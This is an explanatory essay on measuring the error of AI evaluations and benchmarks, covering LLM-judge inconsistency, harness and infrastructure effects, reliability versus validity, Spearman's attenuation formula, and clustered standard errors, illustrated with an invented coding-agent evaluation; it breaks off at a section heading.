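# Measuring the error of AI evaluations in order to design better ones

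## What counts as the error of an evaluation?

An AI evaluation is a test procedure that gives an AI system tasks and turns its behaviour into a score or verdict. Public evaluations that many groups share are usually called benchmarks. Early benchmarks for large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind chatbots) mostly asked questions and compared the replies with an answer key. Many newer ones test agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps and can run programs, edit files or query databases. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, list the purposes of such tests, including tracking progress, comparing systems and estimating risks. They also point out that several provisions of the European Union's AI Act rely on benchmarks.

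A score from an evaluation is a measurement and carries error like any other. An invented case shows where the error gets in.

### One score and the choices behind it

Suppose a software company wants to know how well a coding agent repairs faults in the company's own programs. An engineer picks 100 past faults from the records and writes one prompt to go with them. Each fault is an item, meaning one question or task in an evaluation. The model works inside a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic through which it handles a task. It gets one attempt per item and submits a patch, a set of changes to the code. A grader, which can be a person, a program or another language model, scores each answer. This company uses a language model, called an LLM judge, to compare each patch with the repair a programmer made at the time and give it a mark out of 100. A patch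 passes if its mark is 75 or more. Seventy patches pass, and the engineer reports a pass rate of 70%.

(The word "harness" has a second use, for the machinery that hands out items and collects results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, calls that an evaluation harness and calls the software around the model an agent harness, or scaffold.)

The engineer could reasonably have done almost every step differently. She could have drawn another 100 faults from the same records, and some would have been easier. She could also have worded them better. Anthropic's guide describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it at a specific path. An agent could follow the instructions and still fail. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates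 that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are broken.

The wording of the prompt is another source of error. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public table of results for 15 agents, reports the fraction of its accuracy that each agent keeps when the instructions are reworded without changing their meaning. The values range from 0.76 to 0.96, so an agent with 70% accuracy would drop to between 53% and 67%.

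The harness can matter far more. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. It scored 95% after an Anthropic researcher fixed faults in the grading and the tasks and moved the model to a less restrictive harness. Anthropic does not separate the two effects, so the harness's share of the 53-point gain is unknown.

The computing resources available during an evaluation can also change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) ran the same model in the same harness on the same Terminal-Bench tasks and changed only the resource limits. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the tightest one. Infrastructure trouble can also keep items from running. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* mentions that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified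 problems for two of its models for this reason. If five of the 100 items in our example had failed to start, the engineer would have had to decide whether to count them as failures, which would leave the score at 70%, or exclude them, which would raise it to 74%.

An evaluation's score can also change when the same evaluation is run again with nothing altered. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs by coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Setting the model's temperature (the control for randomness in its output) to zero did not remove the variation.

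*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a close real counterpart to this judge. Its coding benchmarks, built from Meta's own code, use an LLM judge to compare an agent's patch with the one the programmers had adopted. On two companion benchmarks of 105 and 150 tasks, up to one verdict in six changed between identical runs. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total, so if 17 verdicts out of 100 change, nine from pass to fail and eight from fail to pass, the total moves by only one point. Replacing the judge changed the scores more. A Claude model scored the agents about 11.5 points higher than a GPT model did, though both ranked them in the same order.

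The pass mark of 75 is also a design choice. On two of the Meta benchmarks, the best model passed so many tasks that its score was close to the ceiling, so the pass mark was raised from 60 to 75, which lowered every model's pass rate. That is sensible if the aim is to tell models apart, but it means that the level of the score depends partly on how the benchmark was designed.

Whether all this counts as error depends on what the engineer claims. She wants to say that the agent can repair about 70% of faults of this kind, and the chance selection of faults, the wording and the judge can all make that figure wrong. She could hardly be wrong if she said only that this judge passed 70 of these patches on this occasion, but that isn't what she ran the evaluation to learn.

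Some choices change what an evaluation measures rather than adding error. In Anthropic's experiment, extra resources up to about three times the recommended amount mainly stopped crashes. Beyond that, they let the agent succeed with resource-intensive methods that tighter limits ruled out. Tests under tight and generous limits are both legitimate, but it would be a mistake to compare their scores as if they came from the same test.

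### Errors that average out and errors that stay

Random error varies between repetitions, and averaging them reduces it. The changed verdicts on the Meta benchmarks are mostly random error, and so is the difference between runs of the agent. Statisticians express the size of random error as a standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the average that endlessly repeating the sampling would give.

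Systematic error shifts the score in the same direction on every run. Shahidi and colleagues had three engineers check 58 of their judge's verdicts, and the engineers called 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All five wrong verdicts were fails on tasks whose description left out some detail of the original patch, and the judge marked the agent down for not guessing it. If the company has six items like that, and the agent's patches for them were fine, the score should have been 76% instead of 70%. Averaging fifty runs would make the score more precise, but it would still be about 70%.

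The same choice can produce either kind, depending on what one repeats. If the company keeps one lenient judge for every run, the leniency is systematic. If it draws a different judge for each run and averages, the differences between judges become random error and shrink, and only the leniency that all the judges share is left. So a statement that an evaluation's error is small means little until one knows which parts of the procedure varied. (Estimates of how much each part contributes go by the name of variance components.)

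Two further terms follow from this. Reliability is how far an evaluation gives the same result when someone repeats it with other items, prompts, graders or runs. Validity is how far a score supports the claim that people make from it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, separates consistency from correctness with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. It is perfectly reliable. It is also good enough to show that Tuesday was warmer than Monday. But when it reads one degree above freezing, the true temperature is one below, and anyone who relies on it to protect the water pipes will have burst pipes. The instrument is the same in both cases, and what differs is the claim. (A thermometer whose readings jump about would be little use for either, since low reliability also limits validity.)

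A grader can give consistent scores that are badly wrong. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tests one benchmark's published scoring program on a task whose answer is a set of data records. One submission contained exactly the correct records. Another contained 2,345 invented records in the right format, none of which matched a true record. The program gave both the same total score and the same marks on all six of its dimensions. Comparing the submissions with the true records exposed this error, which agreement between repeated gradings could never have done.

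A study of this kind is a meta-evaluation, which evaluates an evaluation rather than a model. The company could do one cheaply by keeping the 100 patches, asking a few experienced programmers to grade them without seeing the judge's marks, and comparing the two sets of marks. The agent would do no new work, and any result would be a finding about the judge.

### A reliable agent is something else

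The word "reliability" has a second meaning in this field that is easily confused with the first. Engineers call a machine reliable if it does what it should, without failure, under stated conditions. Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission to the American standards institute NIST, quotes a similar definition from an international standard and applies it to agents. An agent is reliable in this sense if it succeeds every time, whereas an evaluation is reliable if it gives the same result every time.

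Two agents could both score 70% on the company's 100 items. One repairs the same 70 faults on every run and never manages the other 30. The other has a 70% chance on each item. The company could use the first agent by keeping the 30 hard cases for its own staff, but it couldn't do this with the second, because the items it fails change from run to run. The evaluation may still measure both agents about equally well. The second agent's lucky and unlucky attempts largely cancel out over 100 items and several runs, so its average is quite steady even though its results on individual items vary.

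Princeton's tracker measures this property of agents. In the study behind it, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents five times on each task in two benchmarks, GAIA (web research and file handling) and τ-bench (simulated customer service). The study has twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety. The measure called outcome consistency is 1 for an agent that always passes a given task or always fails it, and 0 for an agent that passes half the time. Over many repetitions, the first of the company's two agents would score 1 and the second about 0.16.

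An agent that fails a task every time counts as consistent, so consistency can be high when accuracy is low. The least accurate agent on Princeton's table passes 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one that passes 50.3% has 0.55. It is less clear whether consistency usually rises with accuracy. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of CORE-Bench, found that more accurate agents were more consistent, but its sample was small. Rabanser and colleagues often found smaller models at least as consistent as larger ones.

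All of these figures depend on a grader, so they mix the agent's reliability with the grader's. Suppose an agent submits the same correct patch five times, and the judge passes it four times and fails it once. The agent's outcome consistency is 0.36, even though its work never varied. The tracker's original formula would have given 0, because an error in the calculation turned every result short of unanimity into zero. Outside readers spotted the mistake, and Princeton corrected it.

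A grader can also create this appearance by failing to run. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined an airline customer-service benchmark that graded a conversation only once it had formally ended. One general-purpose agent often closed with a message that did not trigger the ending, so only 51% of its conversations reached the grader, and the system recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded them all, the agent's accuracy on tasks involving the airline's database rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and a 13-point gap to a rival harness disappeared. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database alone, but in 23 other cases the agent had made the required change and still scored zero. Liu studied accuracy, but the same fault would also distort a measure of consistency. An agent that fixes the same booking correctly in five out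 of five attempts, but closes two of them with a message that doesn't trigger the ending, would appear to fail two times in five.

A wrong answer key, by contrast, rejects the same correct answer on every run. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues could compare results with and without them. Without the faulty tasks, almost all the agents looked better at predicting their own success, because they were no longer marked down for being rightly confident, but their consistency did not reliably improve. This fits the distinction between the two kinds of error, in which intermittent grading faults make a consistent agent look erratic and persistent ones make it look overconfident.

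### What the score is for

The company might want its 70% for several purposes, and an error that ruins one may be harmless for another.

A buyer choosing between two agents needs to know which is better. A judge that takes six points off both scores doesn't change their order, and the two judges at Meta, 11.5 points apart, would have led to the same purchase. The order can be wrong when an error affects only one agent, as in Liu's airline case, or when random error is as large as the gap between the agents. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences of less than 3 points on leaderboards for coding agents until the test conditions are known to match. Given the spread that Bjarnason and colleagues found between single runs, that threshold looks, if anything, slightly too low.

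Tracking progress means comparing scores from different dates. A constant offset still cancels, but over a year the offset often changes, because evaluations get new versions too. A release of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, changed the criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 stored conversations, 77 verdicts flipped and the models' scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, although the agents' behavior was the same. If next year's version of the agent scores 78%, but the company has switched to a newer judge by then, it can't tell how much of the 8-point gain is progress.

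Evaluations have the least room for error when they are used to decide whether a model has passed a threshold for a dangerous capability. Developers make these decisions under published rules such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. The score is not compared with another model's or with an earlier one, so an offset cannot cancel out and the level itself has to be right. If the 100 items were about breaking into computer networks and a score of 75% triggered stricter safeguards, the six badly described items would keep a model that should score 76% at 70%, below the threshold, on every rerun. If the threshold were 90%, the same error would not affect the decision.

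The direction of an error also matters, because a score that is too high wastes the developer's time and money, while one that is too low lets a dangerous model be released with weak safeguards. Most of the faults in the invented evaluation lower the score, as does a poor harness. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means getting the strongest performance a system can give. If CORE-Bench had tested for a dangerous capability, with the threshold at 75%, the first result would have cleared the model, at 33 points below the threshold, and the second would have put it 20 points above.

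## Why measure reliability before redesigning an evaluation?

The engineer at the software company has a 70% pass rate that she doesn't fully trust and a week to improve the evaluation. She could write clearer task descriptions, replace the judge, add another 100 faults or run the agent several times on each one. The argument that she should first find out how large the error is, and where it comes from, has four premises:

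1. To choose between two designs, she has to be able to tell a real improvement from noise.
2. The largest source of error differs from one domain to another, so people who go by intuition will often work on the wrong part.
3. Low reliability limits validity.
4. A result without an estimate of its error cannot carry a high-stakes decision.

The fourth premise has the most advocates. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, pointed out in *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) that a decision not to release a model can cost its developer a great deal of money, and that the developer might challenge it in court. Apollo thought that current evaluations would not survive such scrutiny. It compared the field with aviation, which had only informal standards until about 1950 and began backing its safety rules with statistics in about 1960. It placed evaluations of dangerous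 capabilities at the stage of the first aviation pioneers, who were mostly trying to get planes to fly.

Open Philanthropy gave a similar reason in its call for research proposals on evaluations, due in April 2025. Developers have promised to take precautions once a model reaches a given capability, and those promises only work if someone can measure the capability accurately. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, start from the premise that in a science, instruments give consistent results, the results hold outside the test, and researchers keep refining both. Mayne, in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, argues that evaluations steer scarce researchers and grants towards the risks that look worst, so an evaluation that overstates one risk draws people away from the others.

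### Telling an improvement from luck

Suppose the engineer rewrites the judge's instructions. Programmers grade 50 patches, and the old judge agrees with them on 40. They grade another 50, and the new judge agrees with them on 43. Agreement has risen from 80% to 86%, but the standard error of that difference is about 7.5 points. A 6-point gain would be unsurprising even if the new instructions were no better, so she can't tell whether her week of work improved the judge.

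Apollo gives an example in which the design of a test determined which model scored higher. In 2023 Google used a new prompting technique to report a record score for its Gemini Ultra model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, putting it above OpenAI's GPT-4. When each model answered every question 32 times and only the majority answer counted, GPT-4 scored higher. Days later Microsoft published another technique and narrowly beat Google's record.

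These results are old, and so are Apollo's other examples, many of which concern models that had trouble with the formatting of a question. Critics of the post replied that moderate training on similar questions would fix most of that, and they may be right about multiple-choice tests. But the much more recent agents on Princeton's table still lose between 4% and 24% of their accuracy when someone rewords their instructions.

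The second premise does not appear in Apollo's post and rests on individual cases. At Meta, changing the judge moved the scores by 11.5 points. In the airline benchmark that Liu examined, half of one agent's conversations never reached the grader, so improving the judge would not have helped. On CORE-Bench, the problems came from some mix of the grading, the tasks and the harness. A team that fixed one of these evaluations and then tried the same fix first on the next would have started in the wrong place.

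That makes the premise plausible, but it doesn't show that intuition usually fails. Someone who read twenty of the failed airline conversations would probably have noticed how they ended. The premise is more convincing for errors that nobody can see in a single transcript, such as a verdict that changes when the judge reads the same patch again.

### What noise does to validity

The third premise has a mathematical basis. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman described how measurement error weakens the relation between two sets of scores. Personality Project's *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* quotes him as saying that the relation has been "attenuated".

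Suppose the company has scored several coding agents on its evaluation and recorded how well each does in daily use. The daily record is the criterion, meaning what the evaluation should predict. One common measure of validity is the correlation between the two, which is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they have no such relation.

Each observed score consists of a true score, the average over endless repetitions, and an error. Reliability, as a number, is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.) If the errors in the evaluation have nothing to do with the errors in the daily record, they don't change how far the two sets of scores move together. They do make each set more spread out. A correlation is the shared movement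 divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so noise leaves the top of the fraction alone and enlarges the bottom. The standard deviation of the true scores is √reliability times that of the observed scores, which gives Spearman's formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion)

With a true correlation of 0.9, a test reliability of 0.5 and a criterion reliability of 0.8, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities is about 0.63, and the observed correlation is about 0.57. The scores then account for 32% of the variation in daily performance, whereas noiseless measurements would account for 81%. If the company raised the test's reliability to 0.8 by averaging over more runs, the observed correlation would rise to 0.72 without any change to the tasks. Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017) explain in *Measurement versus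 prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* that a test's correlation with a criterion can never exceed the square root of the test's reliability, which is about 0.71 for a reliability of 0.5.

*A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* shows the effect in real data. Psychologists took pairs of tests with plenty of data and repeatedly discarded part of it, which lowered the reliability. The correlations they then observed were, on average, too low. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (Karvelis and Diaconescu, 2025) points out that low reliability also shrinks the differences between groups, so comparing groups instead of individuals does not avoid the problem.

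*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) shows how much less reliable measures increase the sample a study needs. To have a good chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, a study needs 29 people if both measures are perfectly reliable and 84 if each has a reliability of 0.6. In an AI evaluation, the sample consists of models instead of people, and Princeton's table has 15. A noisy evaluation may therefore predict real performance quite well, but its designers would have too few models to show it.

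High reliability does not guarantee a high observed correlation, because the true correlation is a separate factor in the formula. If the true correlation is 0.1, the observed correlation is at most 0.1 even with perfect reliability. An LLM judge that always favours long answers, for example, is consistent but biased. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. If the company used the same judge for its evaluation and its record of daily work, the judge's biases would affect both, and the observed correlation could be higher than the true one.

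### The same test can have two reliabilities

A reliability coefficient depends on who takes the test. Hedge and colleagues gave students seven classic psychological tasks twice, three weeks apart. In one task, the students saw a large letter made up of small ones, such as an H built from S's, and had to identify either the large letter or the small ones. People usually respond faster to the large letter, and this effect was robust and similar in size in both sessions. But its estimated reliability was zero, because the students differed so little in the size of the effect that their ranking in the first session did not predict their ranking in the second.

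The reliability of an AI evaluation also depends on how much the tested models differ. Suppose the company's pass rate has a standard error of 3 points, so the error variance is 9. If the company tests a mixture of old and new agents whose true pass rates have a standard deviation of 12 points, the reliability is 144/(144 + 9), or 0.94. If it tests only the newest agents, whose standard deviation is 3 points, the reliability drops to 9/(9 + 9), or 0.5, although the test is just as precise. A benchmark's owner could raise the published reliability coefficient by adding a few very weak models to the table.

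This doesn't refute the third premise, since it is harder to predict which of several similar agents will do best. But it means that a coefficient from one group of models can't be applied to another, and that anyone who reports one should also give the error in points. The coefficient is little use for deciding whether a single model has passed a threshold, because it describes how well the test separates models from each other.

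### How to make a test more reliable and less useful

Raising a test's reliability in the wrong way can lower its validity. The psychologist Jane Loevinger named this the "attenuation paradox" in 1954. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) retells an explanation that Ledyard Tucker gave in 1946. Suppose that all items are equally difficult and agree with each other perfectly. Anyone who passes one item then passes them all, so the only possible scores are zero and full marks. The test is perfectly reliable, but the company couldn't use it to rank the agents within either group.

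Smits and colleagues show a milder version of this with real data. They had diagnoses for 242 patients and the patients' answers to ten questions about depression, and they picked five of the questions in two ways. Cronbach's alpha, the usual estimate of reliability from the agreement between items, was 0.80 for the five that agreed best with each other, and these correlated 0.33 with the diagnosis. The five that predicted the diagnosis best had an alpha of only 0.63 but correlated 0.40 with it, as much as the full questionnaire of twenty. One of those five had the weakest relation of all ten both to the other questions and to the diagnosis, but it still helped, apparently because it covered something the others missed.

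An engineer could make this mistake by deleting every fault on which the agents' results don't fit the general pattern. The remaining items would be consistent with each other, but the evaluation would cover less of what the company's programmers do.

Spearman's formula assumes the true correlation stays fixed, so it is safe to use when the company averages over more runs of the same items. Swapping items changes the true correlation too, and the formula doesn't predict whether it will rise or fall. Smits and colleagues add that alpha is only a lower limit on reliability, and they construct a case where reliability is 0.8 and alpha is zero. A test of varied skills can therefore look much noisier than it is when judged by alpha.

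Psychologists can't easily repeat a test instead of relying on alpha, because people remember their answers. A model that starts each run with an empty memory doesn't have that problem, so AI evaluators can often measure variation between runs directly rather than infer it as psychologists do.

Researchers disagree about how often the paradox matters in practice. Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, accepted that it exists but thought people greatly exaggerated its extent in ordinary ability tests. Engelhard, in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, recounts that Harold Gulliksen noticed the paradox in 1945 but left it out of his own textbook five years later.

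### Decisions with a lot at stake

Apollo would like evaluators to be able to say, for example, that a bad outcome has a probability below 1 in 10,000 under normal conditions of use. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent runs without a bad outcome, and the runs would have to be a fair sample of normal use.

Critics of Apollo's post doubted that such a sample is possible. A few quantities, such as temperature, humidity, pressure and speed, describe most of the conditions that matter to an aeroplane, and airlines keep their planes within the tested range. People use language models in situations that differ in far more ways. One critic suggested restricting where models operate instead of trying to test them for everything. Apollo's side answered that evaluators should still try to capture most of the variation, and that if they failed, they would at least learn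 that the variation was too great.

An error estimate can be useful even if it is incomplete, although the critics have a good case against guarantees. If the company rewords its prompts and the score moves by 10 points, the total error is probably at least that large, whatever else varies in daily use. Relying on a 5-point margin would then be unwise. Comparing two designs is easier still, because the engineer can test both under the same few conditions.

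An error estimate is also not enough to justify a decision, because the decision depends on assumptions that rerunning the test can't check. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list the assumptions a developer must make to infer from a failed test that a model is safe. The evaluators must have thought of all the relevant ways the model could do harm and drawn out its full abilities. The test task must also be a necessary step towards the dangerous one, so that a model that fails the test can't do the dangerous task by another route. Barnett and Thiergart think that many of these assumptions can't currently be justified, especially for systems that act on their own.

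Some decisions don't need an error estimate. If a model breaks into a well-defended network during a test, one documented success is enough to show that it can. Some of Apollo's critics thought that frightening demonstrations like this would do more for policy than careful statistics. Such a demonstration establishes that a capability exists, provided that the grading is right and nobody helped the model, but not how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use. Mayne worries about evaluations that blur this distinction. He concedes that alarming demonstrations probably bring in more money and talent than they misdirect. He still opposes overstating risks, because the field loses credibility, the new money stays with whichever threat attracted it, and bad evaluations make it hard to see whether anyone is making progress.

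The fourth premise is therefore too broad. It holds when a result is near a threshold, or when someone wants to use a model's failure on a test as evidence that the model is safe. Most decisions to release a model rely on such failures.

### Are new tests more urgent?

A benchmark is saturated once the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. If that happens within a year, time spent estimating its error may be wasted, and it might be better to write a harder benchmark. In its call, Open Philanthropy asked for both kinds of work but put harder tests first.

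One of its examples was FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The best models scored below 2% when it came out, and by early 2025 OpenAI had reported 25% for its o3 model. The same model scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which the previous best had been 56%.

Such rapid gains seem a better reason to check an evaluation before publication than to skip the checks, since a test with a short useful life leaves little time to find its faults afterwards. Harder items are also harder to check, so rushing to write them is likely to introduce more errors. And some of what an evaluator learns stays useful after the items are obsolete. A company that knows how often its judge contradicts itself on patches can use that knowledge in next year's evaluation, if it keeps the judge.

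Cost is a more serious difficulty. Weidinger and colleagues report that a single run of HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. Five runs would have taken $190,000 and 100,000 hours. Evaluators with a fixed budget have to fund repeat runs by cutting something else, most obviously new test items.

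### Judging a measure without a better one

A philosopher might object that the project is circular. Finding the error in a measurement requires comparing it with a better one, and if the company had a better measurement of its agent's skill, it would use that instead. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* (Cupples, 2018) describes the same problem with the first thermometers. To build one, people needed to know how the volume of a liquid depends on temperature, but they couldn't find that out without a thermometer.

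*Inventing Temperature* (Chang, 2004) describes how scientists made progress anyway. They could mark the freezing and boiling points of water on a tube and divide the distance between them into 100 equal parts. But thermometers with different liquids agreed only at those two points. In a table from the book, reproduced in NYU lecture notes, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 degrees and a water thermometer 26 when a mercury thermometer reads 50. The liquids expand differently, and nobody could say which of them was right.

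In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He varied how thermometers of the same type were made and checked whether they still agreed with each other. If they didn't, something was wrong with the type, because the same situation can't have two temperatures. Air thermometers did best. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses, in its account of Chang, that this was no final proof. Regnault could always have varied something else, and at some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough to build on. His tests stopped at about 340°C and did not establish that air expands in exact proportion to temperature.

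Chang calls the general process epistemic iteration. Scientists start from knowledge they have no firm proof of, use it to build an instrument, and use the instrument to correct the knowledge. Something similar happened when the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much a piece of clay shrank, and his critics used other methods. According to Chang, as quoted in the NYU notes, each of those methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

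Evaluators can apply Regnault's test by checking whether their measurements agree. The two judges at Meta agreed on the order of the agents but not on their scores, so only the order passes. At least one judge must be wrong about the scores, and we can know this without knowing the correct scores.

Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence than agreement between thermometers that use air, clay and mercury. Those materials have little in common, so their agreement is hard to explain unless they all respond to temperature. Two language models have probably learned from much of the same text, so they may agree because they make the same mistakes. Agreement between a language model and a programmer, or between a judge and a program that runs the code, is better evidence than agreement between two models.

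In another respect, evaluators are better off than Regnault was, because for many items someone can check the answer directly, by running the patch or looking up the correct records. The circularity is a real obstacle only for broad claims, such as the claim that an agent can do the work of a junior programmer, because these have no answer key.

### A strong claim and a weak one

People who argue for measuring reliability first may mean either of two things. The stronger claim is that nobody can improve an evaluation without having measured its reliability. A checklist for psychological questionnaires comes close to this by stating that "a tool cannot be valid unless shown reliable". *To Check or Not to Check?*, a comment on the checklist, rejects the statement, arguing that raising reliability can lower validity. The statement is also mistaken because a test can be reliable before anyone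 has shown that it is.

The strong claim is also false for AI evaluations. Some Terminal-Bench tasks left out where to save the script. Anyone who reads them can see the problem, and adding the missing path improves the evaluation. A reliability estimate would not have made that repair more justified. Weidinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer who learns from users that its model's code works but that people misunderstand it, and who then adds a test of readability. That test would also improve the evaluation, by filling a gap in coverage that repeated runs would never reveal.

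At the least, measurement makes improvement faster and lets others check it. Once psychologists knew that several classic tasks were poor at distinguishing between individuals, some set out to redesign them. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports five experiments with modified versions, two of which gave reliable estimates for individuals in fewer than 100 trials. Hedge and colleagues had used 720 trials for each of their versions of two such tasks. Readers can see that the new tasks are better because there were figures for the old ones.

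This supports the second half of the weak claim more than the first. No other team redesigned the same tasks by intuition, so nobody knows how much time the measurements saved. For the engineer, the case for measuring first depends on how much work it takes. She can repair the badly described tasks as soon as she sees them. She can also rerun the judge on the 100 stored patches, without rerunning the agent, and count how many verdicts change. If two change, she can ignore the judge's inconsistency and spend the week on the tasks, but if twenty change, rewriting the tasks is unlikely to be enough.

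## How far would a score move with other questions or a second run?

The engineer's 70% score would change somewhat with another 100 faults or a second run, and she can estimate the combined effect from the results she already has.

The Anthropic paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to do this for language models. It treats the items as a random sample from a much larger population of possible items, and the score as an estimate of the average over that population. Anthropic's short summary of the paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), calls this population a "question universe".

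The choice of questions affects a score even when a model's answers never vary. Suppose one model always gets the same 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another always gets the same 52. A rerun would change nothing, but Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a new set of questions could easily reverse their order. The choice of questions isn't a source of error when people care about the particular questions asked, as with a driving test that uses a published list or a famous open problem in mathematics.

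When each item is a pass or a fail, the standard error of the score is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the pass rate and n the number of items. For 70% on 100 items this is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which gives 70% ± 9, or 61% to 79%. If the engineer drew new samples again and again, about 95% of the intervals she calculated this way would contain the population average. With 500 items the interval shrinks to about ±4. Halving it always takes four times as many items, because n sits under a square root.

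### Items that come in groups

The formula assumes that each item was drawn independently. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. Ten questions about one passage therefore provide less information than ten questions about ten different passages.

Miller's correction, the clustered standard error, starts from the ordinary variance. For every pair of items in the same group, it multiplies the two items' distances from the mean score, and it adds up these products (counting each pair in both orders) and divides by n². If items in a group tend to succeed and fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. Miller applied this to real results from Anthropic's models:

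| Evaluation | Items | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (school maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The 9,622 DROP questions were about as informative as 1,030 independent ones would have been.

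Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how much grouping matters by drawing many small evaluations from larger ones. One of these larger evaluations, GSM-Symbolic, generates variants of school maths problems from templates. The score's standard deviation between draws was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% intervals were as narrow as with 100, and only 51% of them contained the true score.

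Coding tasks from the same repository (the code for one software project) are less alike. All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 repositories, but the repository accounts for only about 3% of the variation in results. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so they measured it about as precisely as 26 random tasks would.

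According to an old formula from survey research, grouping multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. If the company's 100 faults came from ten programs, ten from each, a correlation of 0.034 (the SWE-bench figure) would widen the engineer's interval from ±9 to about ±10. A correlation of 0.74, which Qiu found for the maths templates, would widen it to ±25.

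Estimating this correction from the evaluation's own results works badly when there are few groups. On SWE-bench, intervals that Qiu made by resampling whole repositories contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one, because results from a single repository can't show how much repositories differ. Earlier results from other agents can help. Qiu used the public results of ten other agents to predict the effect of grouping on a typical new agent to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories.

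### Several attempts at each item

The engineer could also run the agent several times on each fault. Whether that helps depends on where the variance comes from. Some of it exists because items differ in difficulty, and Wang calls this data noise. The rest, which Wang calls prediction noise, exists because the same model gives different answers to the same item. With K attempts per item,

variance of the score = (data variance + prediction variance / K) / n

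so extra attempts shrink only the prediction part. In an example from Miller, the chance of passing an item is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance 1/6. With 100 items, the standard error is 5.0 points for one attempt per item, 4.1 for two and 3.5 for four. It never falls below 2.9, however many attempts she pays for. She would also reach 3.5 with 200 items and one attempt each, which takes half as many runs as 100 items with four. New items are the better use of runs, if she has them.

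An evaluator who runs each item several times needs to average the attempts on each item before calculating the standard error. Treating 400 attempts on 100 items as 400 independent items would give a standard error of 2.5 points instead of 3.5.

Miller advises against removing the prediction noise by setting the model's temperature to zero. Suppose the items in the same example are true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, the model (at least in theory) always gives its more probable answer, so every item becomes a certain pass or a certain fail. The prediction variance disappears, but the data variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is the same as for a single attempt at the normal temperature, but averaging over repeated attempts can no longer reduce it. The setting can also change what the evaluation measures. One coding model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of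 tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

When a model answers multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, a better method is to score each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct option. This removes the prediction noise without changing the temperature.

### Comparing two agents on the same items

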